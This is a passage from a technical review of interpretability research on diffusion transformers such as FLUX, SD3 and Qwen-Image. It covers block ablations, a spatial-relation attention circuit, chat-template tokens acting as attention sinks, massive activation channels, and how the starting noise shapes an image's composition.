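In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested every block of SD3.5-Large, FLUX.1 [dev] (57 blocks) and Qwen-Image in three ways: removing the block, setting the text tokens' vectors to zero at that block, and doubling those vectors. They used 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations, and ran each with the same five seeds. A vision-language model checked whether each image matched its prompt, and two similarity measures compared it with the intact model's image. The results are averages over the five seeds, so they don't show whether a block that matters for one starting noise matters equally for another.

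Removing one of roughly the first six blocks, or one of the last, did the most damage, while removing a middle block usually did little. One exception in FLUX was block 18, on which Surkov and colleagues and Shabalin and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders. Zeroing the text in a block did more harm than removing the block, especially in about the first 20 blocks. Qwen-Image was more robust and was affected mainly by changes to the first or last few blocks. Li and colleagues conclude that early blocks render the meaning of the prompt and late blocks render the fine detail.

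Some of this may follow from how the interventions work. Removing a block leaves the text unchanged, so later blocks can still use it. If the code zeroes the text at block 3 and doesn't restore it, blocks 4 to 56 don't receive the prompt either. Zeroing would then do more harm than removal, and zeroing at an early block would do more harm than at a late one, even if every block used the text in the same way.

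Doubling has a similar complication, because each block normalises a text token's vector before attention, and normalisation cancels a change of scale: LayerNorm(2c) = LayerNorm(c). If the vector is doubled at the block's input, the image tokens in that block attend to the same text as before. The doubling does change the text's residual stream, where the doubled vector outweighs whatever later blocks add. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) probed SD3, SD3.5 and FLUX.1 and found that the meaning of the prompt fades from the text stream with depth. Its remedy is to feed text representations from early layers back in. Doubling may help by slowing the same loss.

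If so, the exact choice of blocks should matter only moderately, and the results for FLUX on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of how well images follow their prompts, fit that. Li and colleagues multiplied the text by 1.5 in five blocks picked from their analysis, and compared this with other choices:

| Blocks with strengthened text | Colour | Shape | 2D spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.732 | 0.491 | 0.294 |
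| five random blocks | 0.762 | 0.507 | 0.312 |
| five chosen blocks | 0.780 | 0.548 | 0.328 |
| all 57 blocks | 0.236 | 0.274 | 0.050 |

Randomly chosen blocks gave 63% of the improvement in colour, 53% in spatial relations and 29% in shape. Using the analysis to choose blocks works better than choosing at random, most clearly for shape, but much of the benefit doesn't depend on the analysis.

The evidence that different attributes belong to different blocks has also weakened. The first version of *Unraveling MMDiT Blocks* used 333 prompts about colour, spatial relations and the number of objects. According to a reader's published notes, doubling the text helped with colour and spatial relations in earlier blocks and with counting in later ones. The current version analyses shape instead of counting and reports that its three attributes behave alike from block to block.

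A layer's depth may be too crude a guide to its role. *FreeFlux* (2025) altered the rotary position codes in one layer of FLUX at a time. These codes rotate each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the grid, which lets attention take location into account. The image changed most when the codes in layer 2 changed, so attention there relies heavily on position, and least when those in layer 0 changed, so attention there relies mainly on content. These layers are close together, and across the whole network the effect did not simply follow depth.

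### A circuit for spatial relations

The most detailed account of a fixed role comes from small networks trained for the purpose. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained PixArt-style models from scratch on 10,000 synthetic images. Each image shows two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background, with a caption such as "red triangle is above blue circle". The tests cover eight spatial relations, and the scenes are simple enough for ordinary image-processing software to check whether the objects are in the right places.

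Wang and colleagues began with a text encoder that gives every token a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the sentence, so the vector for "above" contains no information about the other words. With this encoder, the largest model (12 layers with 12 heads each) got the relation right in 84% of images. Accuracy was only 21% without the position codes, because "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" then give the model the same set of vectors.

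To find the responsible heads, they sorted image tokens by the object they belong to and text tokens by type, such as relation words or shape words. They then averaged the attention between each pair of groups over the denoising steps, which reduced more than ten million attention maps to one table of layers and heads per pair. Two heads stood out, and they work in sequence:

1. Head 8 in layer 2 (L2H8) connects the relation word to places on the canvas. Its score is the dot product (W_Q · p) · (W_K · r), where p is the position code of an image token and r is the vector for the relation word. For "above", the score rises smoothly towards the top of the image. The head then writes a tag onto the image tokens where the first object should go.
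2. Head 3 in layer 4 (L4H3) connects the tagged places to the shape. Image tokens with the tag attend to the word "square", and the head copies the features of a square to them.

L2H8 is active from the first denoising step, when the latent is still pure noise, whereas L4H3 is most active from step 4 to step 8 of 14. Position codes and the relation word are enough to reproduce L2H8's pattern without any latent, so the starting noise doesn't explain the pattern.

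Interventions support both steps. Blocking L2H8's attention to the relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while blocking any other head had a negligible effect. Guessing would give 12.5%, so some information about the relation still got through. Blocking L4H3's attention to the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. To test the link between the two heads, Wang and colleagues gave L4H3 artificial image tokens made only of position codes and L2H8's output. The tagged positions attended to "square", but no clear pattern appeared without the tag.

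When the researchers used T5, the pretrained language model that encodes prompts for PixArt-α, the circuit changed. Blocking attention to the relation word now made little difference. Blocking the second shape word, "circle" in the example above, lowered shape and relation accuracy by 50%. T5 has its own attention layers, which mix the whole sentence into every token, so the vector for "circle" also contains the relation. Wang and colleagues modelled this vector as a sum of four parts:

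V(second shape word) = V_shape2 + V_colour2 + V_shape1 + V_relation

The relation part accounts for about 12% of the variance in T5's output and 21% after the DiT's first transformation of the text. A head in layer 3 turns this part into the same kind of spatial gradient. Subtracting the part for "lower left" and adding three times the part for "lower right" moved the objects accordingly without changing their shapes or colours.

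A third encoder, CLIP, led to a circuit much like T5's, in yet another layer. (The CLIP figures come from a smaller model with six layers.)

| Text encoder | Word that carries the relation | Heads that produce the gradient | Relation accuracy | Accuracy with "the" before the second object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random vectors | relation word | L2H8 | 84% | 86% |
| T5 | mainly the second shape word | L3H7 | 81% | 50% |
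| CLIP | mainly the second shape word | L0H2 and L0H5 | 81% | 82% |

So the function recurs, but the head that performs it and the word it uses depend on the encoder. The last column shows a practical consequence. Adding "the" shifts T5's vector for the second shape along the same directions that encode relations, and the model misplaces the objects, usually towards the lower left. With random vectors, adding "the" doesn't change the other words' vectors. CLIP mixes words as T5 does, but the model using it still places the objects correctly, so mixing alone doesn't make a circuit brittle.

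Evidence from a full-scale model is more limited. PixArt-Sigma, a successor to PixArt-α, achieved nontrivial accuracy for only 8 of 30 object pairs. For the best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information was in the relation word, with some in the nouns. This pattern is closer to that of the small model with random vectors than to that of the small model with T5, even though PixArt-Sigma uses T5. Screening the weights identified three candidate heads.

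### A division of labour within each block

A role might also belong to a type of component and recur in every block. Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, propose that attention gathers the context needed to clean up a patch and the MLP predicts the clean patch from it. They start from the best possible estimate of a clean patch given a limited set of noisy patches, and write it as two functions in a row:

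D(Y) = g(S(Y))

Here Y is the noisy image, the aggregator S selects and summarises the useful patches, and the predictor g reconstructs the target patch from that summary. In a single transformer layer, attention has the form of S. The query and key weights (QK) determine which patches count, and the value and output weights (VO) transform what those patches contribute. The MLP has the form of g. Kang and colleagues also show that a model's error in excess of the ideal denoiser's is at most

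3 · (locality error) + 3L² · (aggregation error) + 3 · (prediction error)

where the locality error is the cost of ignoring distant patches and L limits how far the predictor can magnify a mistake in its input.

This algebra covers only one layer, and a real DiT has dozens, so the team ran three kinds of experiment on trained models. These models generate images of faces or ImageNet classes and take no text prompts.

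In the first, one model's attention determined which patches a second, frozen model could use. At low noise, the second model denoised better with these patches than with patches chosen by a fixed rule such as distance. At high noise, taking the nearest patches worked as well or better. The selections were useful even between models of 131 million and 459 million parameters, so which patches are useful seems to depend at least partly on the images and the task. However, the team averaged attention over all heads and layers, so the result doesn't show which head or layer selects the patches.

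The second experiment concerned the MLP, which one can write as a memory of learned keys kᵣ and values vᵣ:

g(s) = Σᵣ GELU(s · kᵣ + bᵣ) · vᵣ

A vector that matches a key retrieves the corresponding value. Normally each layer has its own keys and values, but Kang and colleagues trained models in which all layers share one bank of them and each layer accesses it through its own projections. In 12-layer models with about the same number of parameters, the shared bank gave better FID than separate banks on all three datasets. A DiT therefore doesn't need a separate store of visual knowledge in each block, although ordinary DiTs may still develop one.

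For the third, they fine-tuned face generators on related images, such as animal faces and stylised portraits, and copied some of the changed weights back into the original model. Starting from the same noise, models with only the new QK weights still produced images close to the original faces. Models with the new VO and MLP weights produced images more like those of the fine-tuned model. Some of this difference is expected, because VO and MLP are two of the three groups of changed weights. A further test used MetFaces, a small collection of portraits from art, and avoided this problem by giving every option the same number of trainable parameters. Training QK alone gave the worst FID of these options in all three models. In the largest model, its FID was 80.2, compared with 75.2 for training VO and MLP together.

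Training VO alone did nearly as well as training the MLP alone, at 76.8 and 75.5 in the same model. In the theory, though, VO is part of the aggregator, along with QK. The experiments therefore support a division between choosing context and supplying appearance better than they support one between attention and the MLP. Kang and colleagues call the link between their framework and the multilayer experiments indirect.

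### Where information is present and where an edit works

Unlike these experiments, probes do not intervene in the network. Chang, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *Does FLUX Know What It’s Writing?*, used them to look for letters in FLUX.1-Fill, a version of FLUX that fills in missing parts of an image. They printed a grid of characters, masked some of them and ran the model with an empty prompt. They trained linear probes on the visible letters, using activations from the first denoising step.

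A probe trained to identify letters in some fonts worked on unseen fonts only in the middle layers. It failed on the autoencoder's latents, although those were enough to recognise the font and whether a letter was a capital. The transformer itself therefore seems to compute a letter's identity independently of its style. The identity can't come from the prompt, which was empty, or from the starting noise, because the letters came from the supplied image. But when the researchers clustered the activations at layer 31 without using labels, the clusters were largely uninterpretable, so although letter identity is present, it isn't the main way the activations differ. The probes also don't test whether the model uses the same representation to draw new letters, because they were only applied to letters it had been given.

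The middle layers of FLUX are also where Li and colleagues could usually remove a block with little damage. The two results are compatible, because the residual stream carries information past a missing block and neighbouring blocks may do similar work. However, the blocks where information is present can differ from the blocks the model depends on.

A similar problem arises in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores activations one layer at a time to find which layers recover the correct fact. If tracing found where the fact was stored, editing the weights there should have worked best. But the tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variance in edit success beyond what the choice of edited layer explained. Even when tracing finds a layer that carries a fact, an edit to a different layer can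 work better.

For diffusion transformers, the closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. Zarei and colleagues removed artists' styles from PixArt-α by training only the five top-ranked blocks. This erased the styles about as well as training the whole model, did less harm to other styles, ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. These are good reasons to use the method, but they are weak evidence about where the model stores styles, because training fewer weights may limit side effects wherever those weights are. A stricter test would train five other blocks for the same number of steps and check whether the styles survived.

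Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark provides a ground truth for where a DiT stores its knowledge. Their rankings differ between PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, between characters and animals, and even between two painters in the same network. A block number found in one model is therefore a poor guide to another model, even one that does the same job. Blocks and heads may still have fixed roles within one trained model, and L2H8 is a convincing example.

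## The case that a few text tokens and channels carry the prompt's meaning

Besides studying a network's blocks and heads, researchers can trace the prompt's meaning through the vectors that those parts process. On one view, a handful of tokens in the text stream, or a small share of the channels (the individual numbers in each token's vector), carry most of that meaning. If so, activations there should vary with what the prompt asks for, and changing them should change what the picture shows.

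### Matching a word to a region

One part of the case is that words and image regions are comparable inside an MM-DiT. *ConceptAttention* uses this to map where a concept such as "dragon" or "sky" appears in an image, without any extra training. The user picks a few one-word concepts, and the text encoder T5 turns each into a vector. These vectors pass through the network alongside the prompt, using the weights for text tokens. In each joint attention layer they attend to the image tokens and to each other:

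o_c = softmax(q_c · k_xcᵀ) · v_xc

Here q_c holds the concepts' queries, and k_xc and v_xc hold the keys and values of the image tokens and the concepts together. The image and prompt tokens never attend to the concepts, so the picture stays the same. Each layer's map compares the attention outputs of the image tokens, o_x, with those of the concepts:

φ = softmax(o_x · o_cᵀ)

The softmax makes the concepts compete for each patch, and the final map is an average over layers.

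To test the maps, the researchers added noise to photographs, passed them through FLUX.1 [schnell] and compared the resulting maps with annotated outlines of the main object. They scored each map by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area the two cover. The mean IoU over 4,276 ImageNet photographs was 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for maps made from FLUX's ordinary attention weights and 69.4% for the vision model DINO. The lead over FLUX's attention weights was larger on photographs with several kinds of object, at 51.4% to 27.0%.

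The maps work only if the concepts can attend to the image. When they could attend only to each other, the mean IoU fell to 34.9%. The vector for "sky" probably becomes useful by taking in content from sky-like patches, which it then resembles. So FLUX can match a word to a region of an existing photograph, but this is weak evidence about how a prompt shapes a new picture, because the concepts can't influence the image. The result does show that text-side tokens readily take in image content, which is central to a more ambitious claim about Qwen-Image.

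### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

Qwen-Image's pipeline encodes a prompt in a chat template, then discards the template's opening instruction. The transformer therefore receives the prompt's tokens followed by five template tokens: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* that these five tokens hold the identity of the object in the picture.

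They began by measuring where the image tokens direct their attention. For a group K of text tokens, the attention mass is

m_K = (1/|I|) · Σᵢ Σⱼ A(i, j)

where i runs over the set I of image tokens, j runs over the tokens in K, and A(i, j) is the attention weight. For the prompt "An apple", averaged over heads, blocks and steps, the template tokens received 23% of the image tokens' attention and the two prompt tokens 2%. A token that draws this much attention without a meaning to explain it is called an attention sink. The pattern also appeared with longer prompts and in two other models that use chat templates:

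| Model and prompts | Average prompt length | Template's share of image-to-text attention | Attention per template token, relative to a prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, short English prompts (GenEval) | 7.9 tokens | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Qwen-Image, long English prompts (DPG-Bench) | 82.1 tokens | 29% | 7.2 times |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese prompts | 60.5 tokens | 36% | 6.2 times |
| FLUX.2, GenEval | 8.1 tokens | 92% | 3.3 times |
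| Krea-2-Turbo, GenEval | 7.9 tokens | 67% | 3.1 times |

When a prompt is long, its words together receive more attention than the template, although each template token still receives more than each word. The attention sink seems to form within the network, because the template tokens receive almost no attention in the first block and the most around block 20 of 60.

The template tokens come after the prompt, so the text encoder could already have stored the prompt's meaning in them. To check, Li and colleagues replaced one prompt's template tokens with those from another prompt. The picture still matched the original prompt. They also averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and substituted the average for the template tokens of 40 others. The median similarity to the original images was 0.99, though the mean was 0.93 because a few pictures changed drastically. Some of those became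 a generic portrait of a person, which the model also draws for an empty prompt. Stronger classifier-free guidance mostly restored the requested object. These results suggest that the template tokens contain very little of the prompt's meaning when they enter the diffusion transformer.

Inside the transformer, their role seems to change. For the next experiments, the team ran a single step of a version of Qwen-Image-2512 distilled to two steps. They generated "An apple" and "A banana", then copied the queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run for more and more of the 1,440 attention heads. When they started with the heads that attend most to the prompt's words, the apple drifted towards the default portrait and no banana appeared. When they started with the heads that attend least to those words, the apple became a banana after they had copied about 18% of the heads.

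Li and colleagues take this as a first sign that the template tokens hold the object's identity. But a head that ignores the prompt's words may be attending to other image tokens rather than to the template. The transplant also copies the image tokens' queries, keys and values, so the banana could have come from those. An experiment in their appendix supports this reading. When they copied the queries, keys and values of only one group of text tokens at a time, neither group produced a banana. Copying the template tokens disrupted the apple after a fraction of the blocks, whereas copying the prompt's tokens changed little until it was done in nearly all the blocks. The team concludes that image tokens carry part of the object's meaning.

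To find out how the template tokens get their content, the researchers blocked part of what those tokens could attend to, starting with the first block and extending the blockade one block at a time. The apple survived when the template tokens couldn't attend to the prompt. It disappeared within two blocks when they couldn't attend to the image. Blocking the image in the first block alone made little difference, which makes sense because the image tokens start as pure noise. The proposed route therefore has three stages:

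1. In the first block, image tokens take the meaning from the prompt's words.
2. In the second block, template tokens read that meaning from the image tokens.
3. In deeper blocks, image tokens repeatedly consult the template tokens.

The evidence that template tokens read from the image in the second block is fairly good, at least for the objects shown. The evidence for the other stages is indirect, because the team did not stop image tokens from attending to the prompt after the first block, or to the template tokens in later blocks. A template token that can't attend to the image may also end up with abnormal content, and the image tokens still attend to it. The apple could then disappear because this abnormal content interferes with the image tokens, even if the template token doesn't normally hold the apple's identity.

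Results from different depths of the network are consistent with a more modest role for the template tokens. The roughly 270 heads that turned the apple into a banana were concentrated in the first ten blocks (89 heads) and the last ten (85). Copying only the early heads changed the object cleanly, copying only the middle ones had almost no effect, and copying only the late ones produced a distorted banana. The object's identity is therefore mostly determined before the image tokens attend much to the template tokens. In *TexTailor*, zeroing the text in one of Qwen-Image's middle blocks also did little damage, although those are the blocks where image tokens should be attending to the template.

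The template tokens also cannot carry identity from one denoising step to the next, because only the latent passes between steps. If they do store identity, the network has to write it into them again at every step.

The practical result is a rule for removing attention heads. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much they attend to the prompt's words and switched off the top ones for the last 80% of the denoising steps. GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions appear, gave these scores, shown with a learned measure of human preference, HPSv3:

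| Heads removed | Rule for choosing them | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| 288 | most attention to the prompt's words | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| 360 | most attention to the prompt's words | 74.7 | 8.76 |
| 288 | most attention to template tokens | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| 288 | random | 51.3 | 4.86 |

Removing 360 heads, a quarter of the total, for four fifths of the run saves 20% of the computation in joint attention. The heads that attend to the prompt can be removed late in the run, when the latent already contains the object. Heads that attend to the template matter more, but removing them did much less harm than removing heads at random, the opposite of what one would expect if they were the main carriers of the prompt's meaning. Random removal is probably more harmful because it includes heads that attend only within the image, and silencing even a few of those breaks the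 picture into unrelated patches.

### What FLUX.2's padding takes from a reference image

FLUX.2 can edit images as well as generate them. During editing, the tokens of a reference image share attention with the text and noisy-image tokens, so content from the reference can reach the output directly or through the text tokens. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, traced both routes with 2,875 editing tasks. The instructions never named the property under study. For example, an instruction might be "draw a chair in this color", with the colour visible only in the reference.

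They used three interventions:

- T2I Lens takes the text tokens' activations partway through an edit and feeds them into a new generation with an empty prompt and no reference. Anything from the reference that appears in the new picture must have been in those text tokens.
- Attention Knockout stops either the text tokens or the image tokens from attending to the reference, in every layer.
- I2I-to-I2I Patching copies the text tokens' activations from one edit into another that has the same instruction but a different reference.

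A vision-language model judged the results:

| Result | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible through T2I Lens | 100% | 91.8% | 0% |
| lost when text can't attend to the reference | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| lost when the image can't attend to the reference | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| transferred by copying all text tokens | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| transferred by copying only padding tokens | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
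| transferred by copying only the instruction's tokens | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

Colour and style travel mainly through the text tokens, and nearly all of that content is in the padding tokens. A person's identity passes directly from the reference to the image. The separation is less clean for identity, because cutting the text off from the reference still destroyed it in 45.6% of cases. Ge and colleagues suspect that the model has backup routes. They also adapted the Lens for colour, choosing a later layer and a single denoising step because colour showed up best that way, so the 100% figure is somewhat inflated.

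The patching results are stronger causal evidence than the apple-and-banana transplant, because copying text tokens alone brought the new colour or style into the picture, and the two edits always started from different noise. The results also match the account of Qwen-Image in one respect: in both models, text-side tokens with no content of their own pick up content from image tokens. In FLUX.2, though, that content comes from a finished reference picture. The experiments do not test whether padding also carries a prompt's meaning when there is no reference.

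### Suppressing the most attended tokens

If heavily attended tokens carry the prompt's meaning, blocking attention to them should make the image match the prompt less closely. Wu and Summa (2026) tested this in SD3 in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*. For each head at each denoising step, they found the token receiving the most attention (the sink) and subtracted 10,000 from its scores before the softmax, which reduces its attention weight to practically zero. The sink was a text token in 47,999 of 48,000 records, but they did not determine whether these tokens were words, padding or markers.

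Wu and Summa suppressed the sinks in block 12, where they were strongest, and compared images for 553 GenEval prompts with normal images from the same seeds. The average CLIP similarity between image and prompt changed by −0.0005 from about 0.33, and the confidence interval for the change included zero. Suppressing sinks in blocks 6, 12 and 18 together made no detectable difference either. Scores from a model that answers questions about images also showed no loss. When Wu and Summa masked ten or more tokens, a learned measure of human preference fell further than it did with random masking, but CLIP similarity held steady even with 50 tokens masked.

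The images themselves changed considerably. On LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images, suppressing one token per head in block 12 gave 0.19, and suppressing five gave 0.31. In a smaller test with 64 prompts, masking the most attended token in all heads gave 0.35, compared with 0.05 for a random token. The images kept the requested subject but often had a new layout, viewpoint or style.

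This looks like a contradiction of the claim about template tokens, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Li and colleagues | Wu and Summa |
|---|---|---|
| Model | distilled Qwen-Image-2512, one step | SD3, 20 steps |
| Text input | prompt plus chat template | prompt encoded by CLIP and T5, no chat template |
| Attention blocked | from template tokens to the image | from all tokens to the sinks |
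| Extent | every block up to a chosen depth | one block or three |
| Outcome | whether the object survives in example images | average scores over 553 prompts |

The direction in which attention is blocked probably matters most. In SD3, the image tokens can't attend to the sink in one block, but they can still attend to other text tokens there and to the sink in every other block. In Qwen-Image, they still attend to the template tokens, but the content of those tokens is corrupted. A missing input may harm a network's output much less than a corrupted one, so both results could hold in the same model.

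The measures also differ. CLIP similarity measures whether an image broadly fits its prompt and is less sensitive to details such as which of two objects is red. It can stay constant while the picture changes a great deal, as it did in the SD3 experiment. The SD3 result therefore doesn't settle whether Qwen-Image's template tokens help to maintain an object. It does show that, in SD3, image tokens can attend heavily to a token that doesn't carry the prompt's meaning.

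Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, tested longer suppression in FLUX.1 [dev], which has no chat template either. Its most prominent sinks include text position 7, the last text position and the bottom-left corner of the image. Removing all three for the whole run lowered the GenEval score from 67.1 to 64.8 but slightly raised the DPG-Bench score, from 83.7 to 84.2. Switching off the 50 heads with the strongest sinks lowered the average over four measures by 4.2%, while zeroing only the sinks' value vectors in those heads lowered it by 0.7%, so most of what these heads contribute seems to come from the other tokens they attend to. In a second model, Z-Image, removing 50 such heads lowered the GenEval score by 3.2 points, against 2.2 for 50 random heads. This gap is much smaller than the pruning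 results for Qwen-Image might suggest, and in the opposite direction.

### A few large channels

A few channels, the individual numbers in a token's vector, might also carry the prompt's meaning. In diffusion transformers, a few channels have values far larger than the rest, known as massive activations, and these channels are the same in every image token.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, found little connection between these activations and the prompt. In SD3, the largest is in channel 810, where the AdaLN gate also peaks. Its size stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily as the noise level fell. When the team zeroed the massive activations in one layer, the images kept their objects, colours and layout but lost fine detail such as hair and texture. On two measures, the altured images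 matched the prompt about as well as the originals did, but they beat the originals in only 2.8% of comparisons on a preference score that the team used to judge detail.

Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They rank the channels in each layer by the size of their average over tokens,

|μ_d| = |(1/N) · Σₙ X[n, d]|

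where X[n, d] is the value of channel d at token n and N is the number of tokens. They then zeroed the top k channels in every layer and at every step of five models, including FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5. Quality and fit to the prompt both collapsed, while zeroing the k lowest-ranked channels had little effect. In models with separate streams, zeroing channels in the text stream mainly hurt the fit to the prompt, and doing so in the image stream also produced unnatural-looking pictures. The test extends earlier work on class-conditioned models, whose condition vectors also concentrate their information in a few dimensions.

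A collapse of this kind could happen even if the zeroed channels didn't hold the meaning. Layer normalisation divides each vector by its spread, and much of that spread comes from the massive channels. Zeroing them therefore greatly magnifies the remaining values that reach the next layer. The control doesn't rule out this explanation, because zeroing the smallest channels hardly alters the spread. Gan and colleagues disturbed one layer and Turri and colleagues disturbed all of them, which also helps to reconcile the two papers.

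To test for spatial structure, Turri and colleagues kept only the top 12 channels of the image tokens and sorted the tokens into two clusters. They labelled the cluster with the stronger activations as the foreground and compared it with the output of a segmentation model. In FLUX.2 [klein], a smaller distilled model, the mean IoU peaked at about 50%, against about 20% for the 12 lowest-ranked channels, with random channels in between. So a channel with a large and nearly constant average can still vary from patch to patch in a way that follows the subject. But the activations came from the last denoising step, when the latent already contains the picture, so these channels may reflect a subject that other parts of the network produced.

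Transport between prompts is a better test, because it replaces values with others from a normal run instead of deleting them. Turri and colleagues generated a source and a target image from the same starting noise with different prompts, and computed

X̃ = X_target ⊙ (1 − M) + X_source ⊙ M

The mask M selects the top k channels at the tokens in the source's foreground. The resulting images coherently combined the source's subject with the target's scene. Transport worked best in the middle layers, and also copying channels from the text stream did not help. This agrees with the apple and banana result, where the object changed only when the copied activations included those of the image tokens.

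The best setting for four of the five models was k = 1,024, which is a third of FLUX.1's 3,072 channels and far more than the few massive ones. When the researchers copied that third in only the middle layers of FLUX.1 [schnell] and left out the spatial mask, the result was almost identical to the source image, so these channels were enough to override the target's prompt.

Whether the large channels are special depends on how well others do in their place. Turri and colleagues repeated the transport with 1,024 channels chosen at random and with the 1,024 lowest-ranked ones. The table gives the similarity between the result and the source image, measured with DINO features, on a scale where 100 means identical:

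| Model | Random channels | Lowest-ranked channels | Top-ranked channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 22.6 | 34.0 | 42.4 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 36.7 | 30.3 | 61.4 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 50.7 | 51.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 4.9 | 5.2 | 48.6 |
| SANA 1.5 | 65.1 | 61.8 | 71.3 |

The top-ranked channels transfer the most in every model. In Qwen-Image they are the only ones that transfer much, which is good evidence that a small set of channels carries the subject's content in that model. In FLUX.2 [klein] and SANA 1.5, almost any 1,024 channels are enough to transfer the subject, so its content must be spread widely across the vector. Turri and colleagues focus on a joint score that increases with resemblance to both source and target. In those two models, the three choices of channels score within 0.3 points of one another.

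The method also works with photographs. Turri and colleagues reconstructed images of real subjects inside the model and carried the top channels into new scenes. In FLUX.1 [dev], their method scored higher than TokenVerse, an existing method, on similarity to the reconstructed subject (85.9 versus 67.0), but lower on fit to the prompt (75.3 versus 82.5). Transporting channels is useful for controlling images whether or not just a few channels carry the prompt's meaning.

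In the prompt-to-prompt tests, however, the source and target images started from the same noise. Their activations may be compatible partly because the images share a layout that neither prompt specified. Turri and colleagues did not repeat the tests with different noise for each image.

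## The case that the starting noise sets much of the image

If images from two prompts share a layout that neither prompt specified, the layout probably comes from the starting noise. Some researchers go further and argue that the noise contains much of the composition before the network processes it, including which areas will be light or dark and where the main object will be. In their view, the network brings out this rough arrangement, and the prompt determines what fills it.

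With a deterministic sampler and a fixed network, prompt and settings, each draw of noise leads to exactly one image. *From Seeds to Semantics* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the function from noise to image may still be too complicated for any practical predictor to learn. The claim about composition is stronger because, if it is right, the link is so simple that a blurred copy of the noise would roughly show the layout of the finished picture.

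### A Gaussian model of the noise-to-image map

To see how this could work in a simplified case, suppose that clean latents followed a Gaussian distribution with the same statistics at every position. Each latent would then be the average latent plus a sum of independent waves, from coarse ones that span the picture to fine ones a few positions wide. In natural images the coarse waves vary far more than the fine ones, because differences such as bright sky over dark ground are much larger than differences in texture. The starting noise has variance 1 at every frequency.

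Take one wave whose strength, measured from the average, has variance λ across the clean latents. Given the noisy latent zₜ, an ideal rectified-flow network predicts the average value of ε − x₀, the noise minus the clean latent. In the Gaussian case this is

v = zₜ · (t − (1 − t)λ) / (t² + (1 − t)²λ)

The sampler follows this velocity from t = 1 to t = 0. With very small steps, the wave's strength along the way is

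zₜ = z₁ · √(t² + (1 − t)²λ)

and at t = 0 it becomes

x₀ = √λ · z₁

The sampler therefore multiplies each wave in the noise by the square root of the variance that real images have at that frequency. It doesn't move the wave or reverse its sign.

For example, a coarse wave might have a variance of 100 and a fine wave a variance of 1, with both at a strength of 0.5 in the noise. In the finished latent, the coarse wave has a strength of 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the fine one 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Reversing the coarse wave in the noise would therefore change the result by 10, and reversing the fine one by only 1. A person looking at the noise can't see the coarse wave because many fine waves of equal strength hide it. The network makes it visible by amplifying it by an amount learned from the training images. So even in this model, the layout depends on the weights as well as the noise.

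The same formulas explain how the noise can determine the layout even though an ideal network's first preview is the same blur for every seed. The network's estimate of the finished wave, as a share of its final strength, is

(1 − t)√λ / √(t² + (1 − t)²λ)

At t = 1 this is zero for every wave. At t = 0.9 it is 74% for the coarse wave and 11% for the fine one, and at t = 0.5 it is 99.5% and 71%. The layout appears early, but not in the first prediction, which fits the small share of influence that *DifFRACT* traced to the image stream at pure noise.

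Wang and Vastola (2025), in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, derived an equivalent solution to the Gaussian case for an older noise convention and compared it with trained networks on three datasets of small images. At high noise, the Gaussian formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the networks' output. The sampling paths are better evidence than this figure, because at high noise almost any description of the data leads to nearly the same prediction. The Gaussian solution matched the first 15–30% of the steps almost perfectly, and using it to skip those steps kept FID within 3% of the full run. Samples made with the formula alone had much the same layout, colours and shading as the networks' images, but different fine textures. Later steps depart from the formula because real images form many clusters, such as cats and cars, rather than one Gaussian cloud.

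The formula also predicts that reversing the sign of all the noise will reverse the image around the average, so that light areas become dark and the two images have a correlation of −1. In *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated such pairs, subtracted the average image for each dataset, class or prompt, and compared the pixels. The mean correlation was between −0.77 and −0.86 in three unconditional models, −0.54 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.45 in a DiT that takes class labels, compared with about zero for unrelated noise. Without the subtraction, the DiT's correlation was −0.07, because two pictures of the same class share many features whatever the noise.

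A linear map would give −1, but so would a nonlinear map with the same symmetry. The test is therefore better at detecting departures from the Gaussian model than at confirming it. Of these five models, the two that take a prompt or a class label depart from it the most.

### Changing one band of the noise

Real images aren't Gaussian, so the model needs support from experiments that change the coarse and fine parts of the noise separately. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Seeds of Structure*, did this and also built a denoiser that contains no neural network. It treats small patches, rather than whole images, as Gaussian:

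1. Cut the noisy image into overlapping patches.
2. Estimate each clean patch from the noisy one.
3. Put the patches back together.

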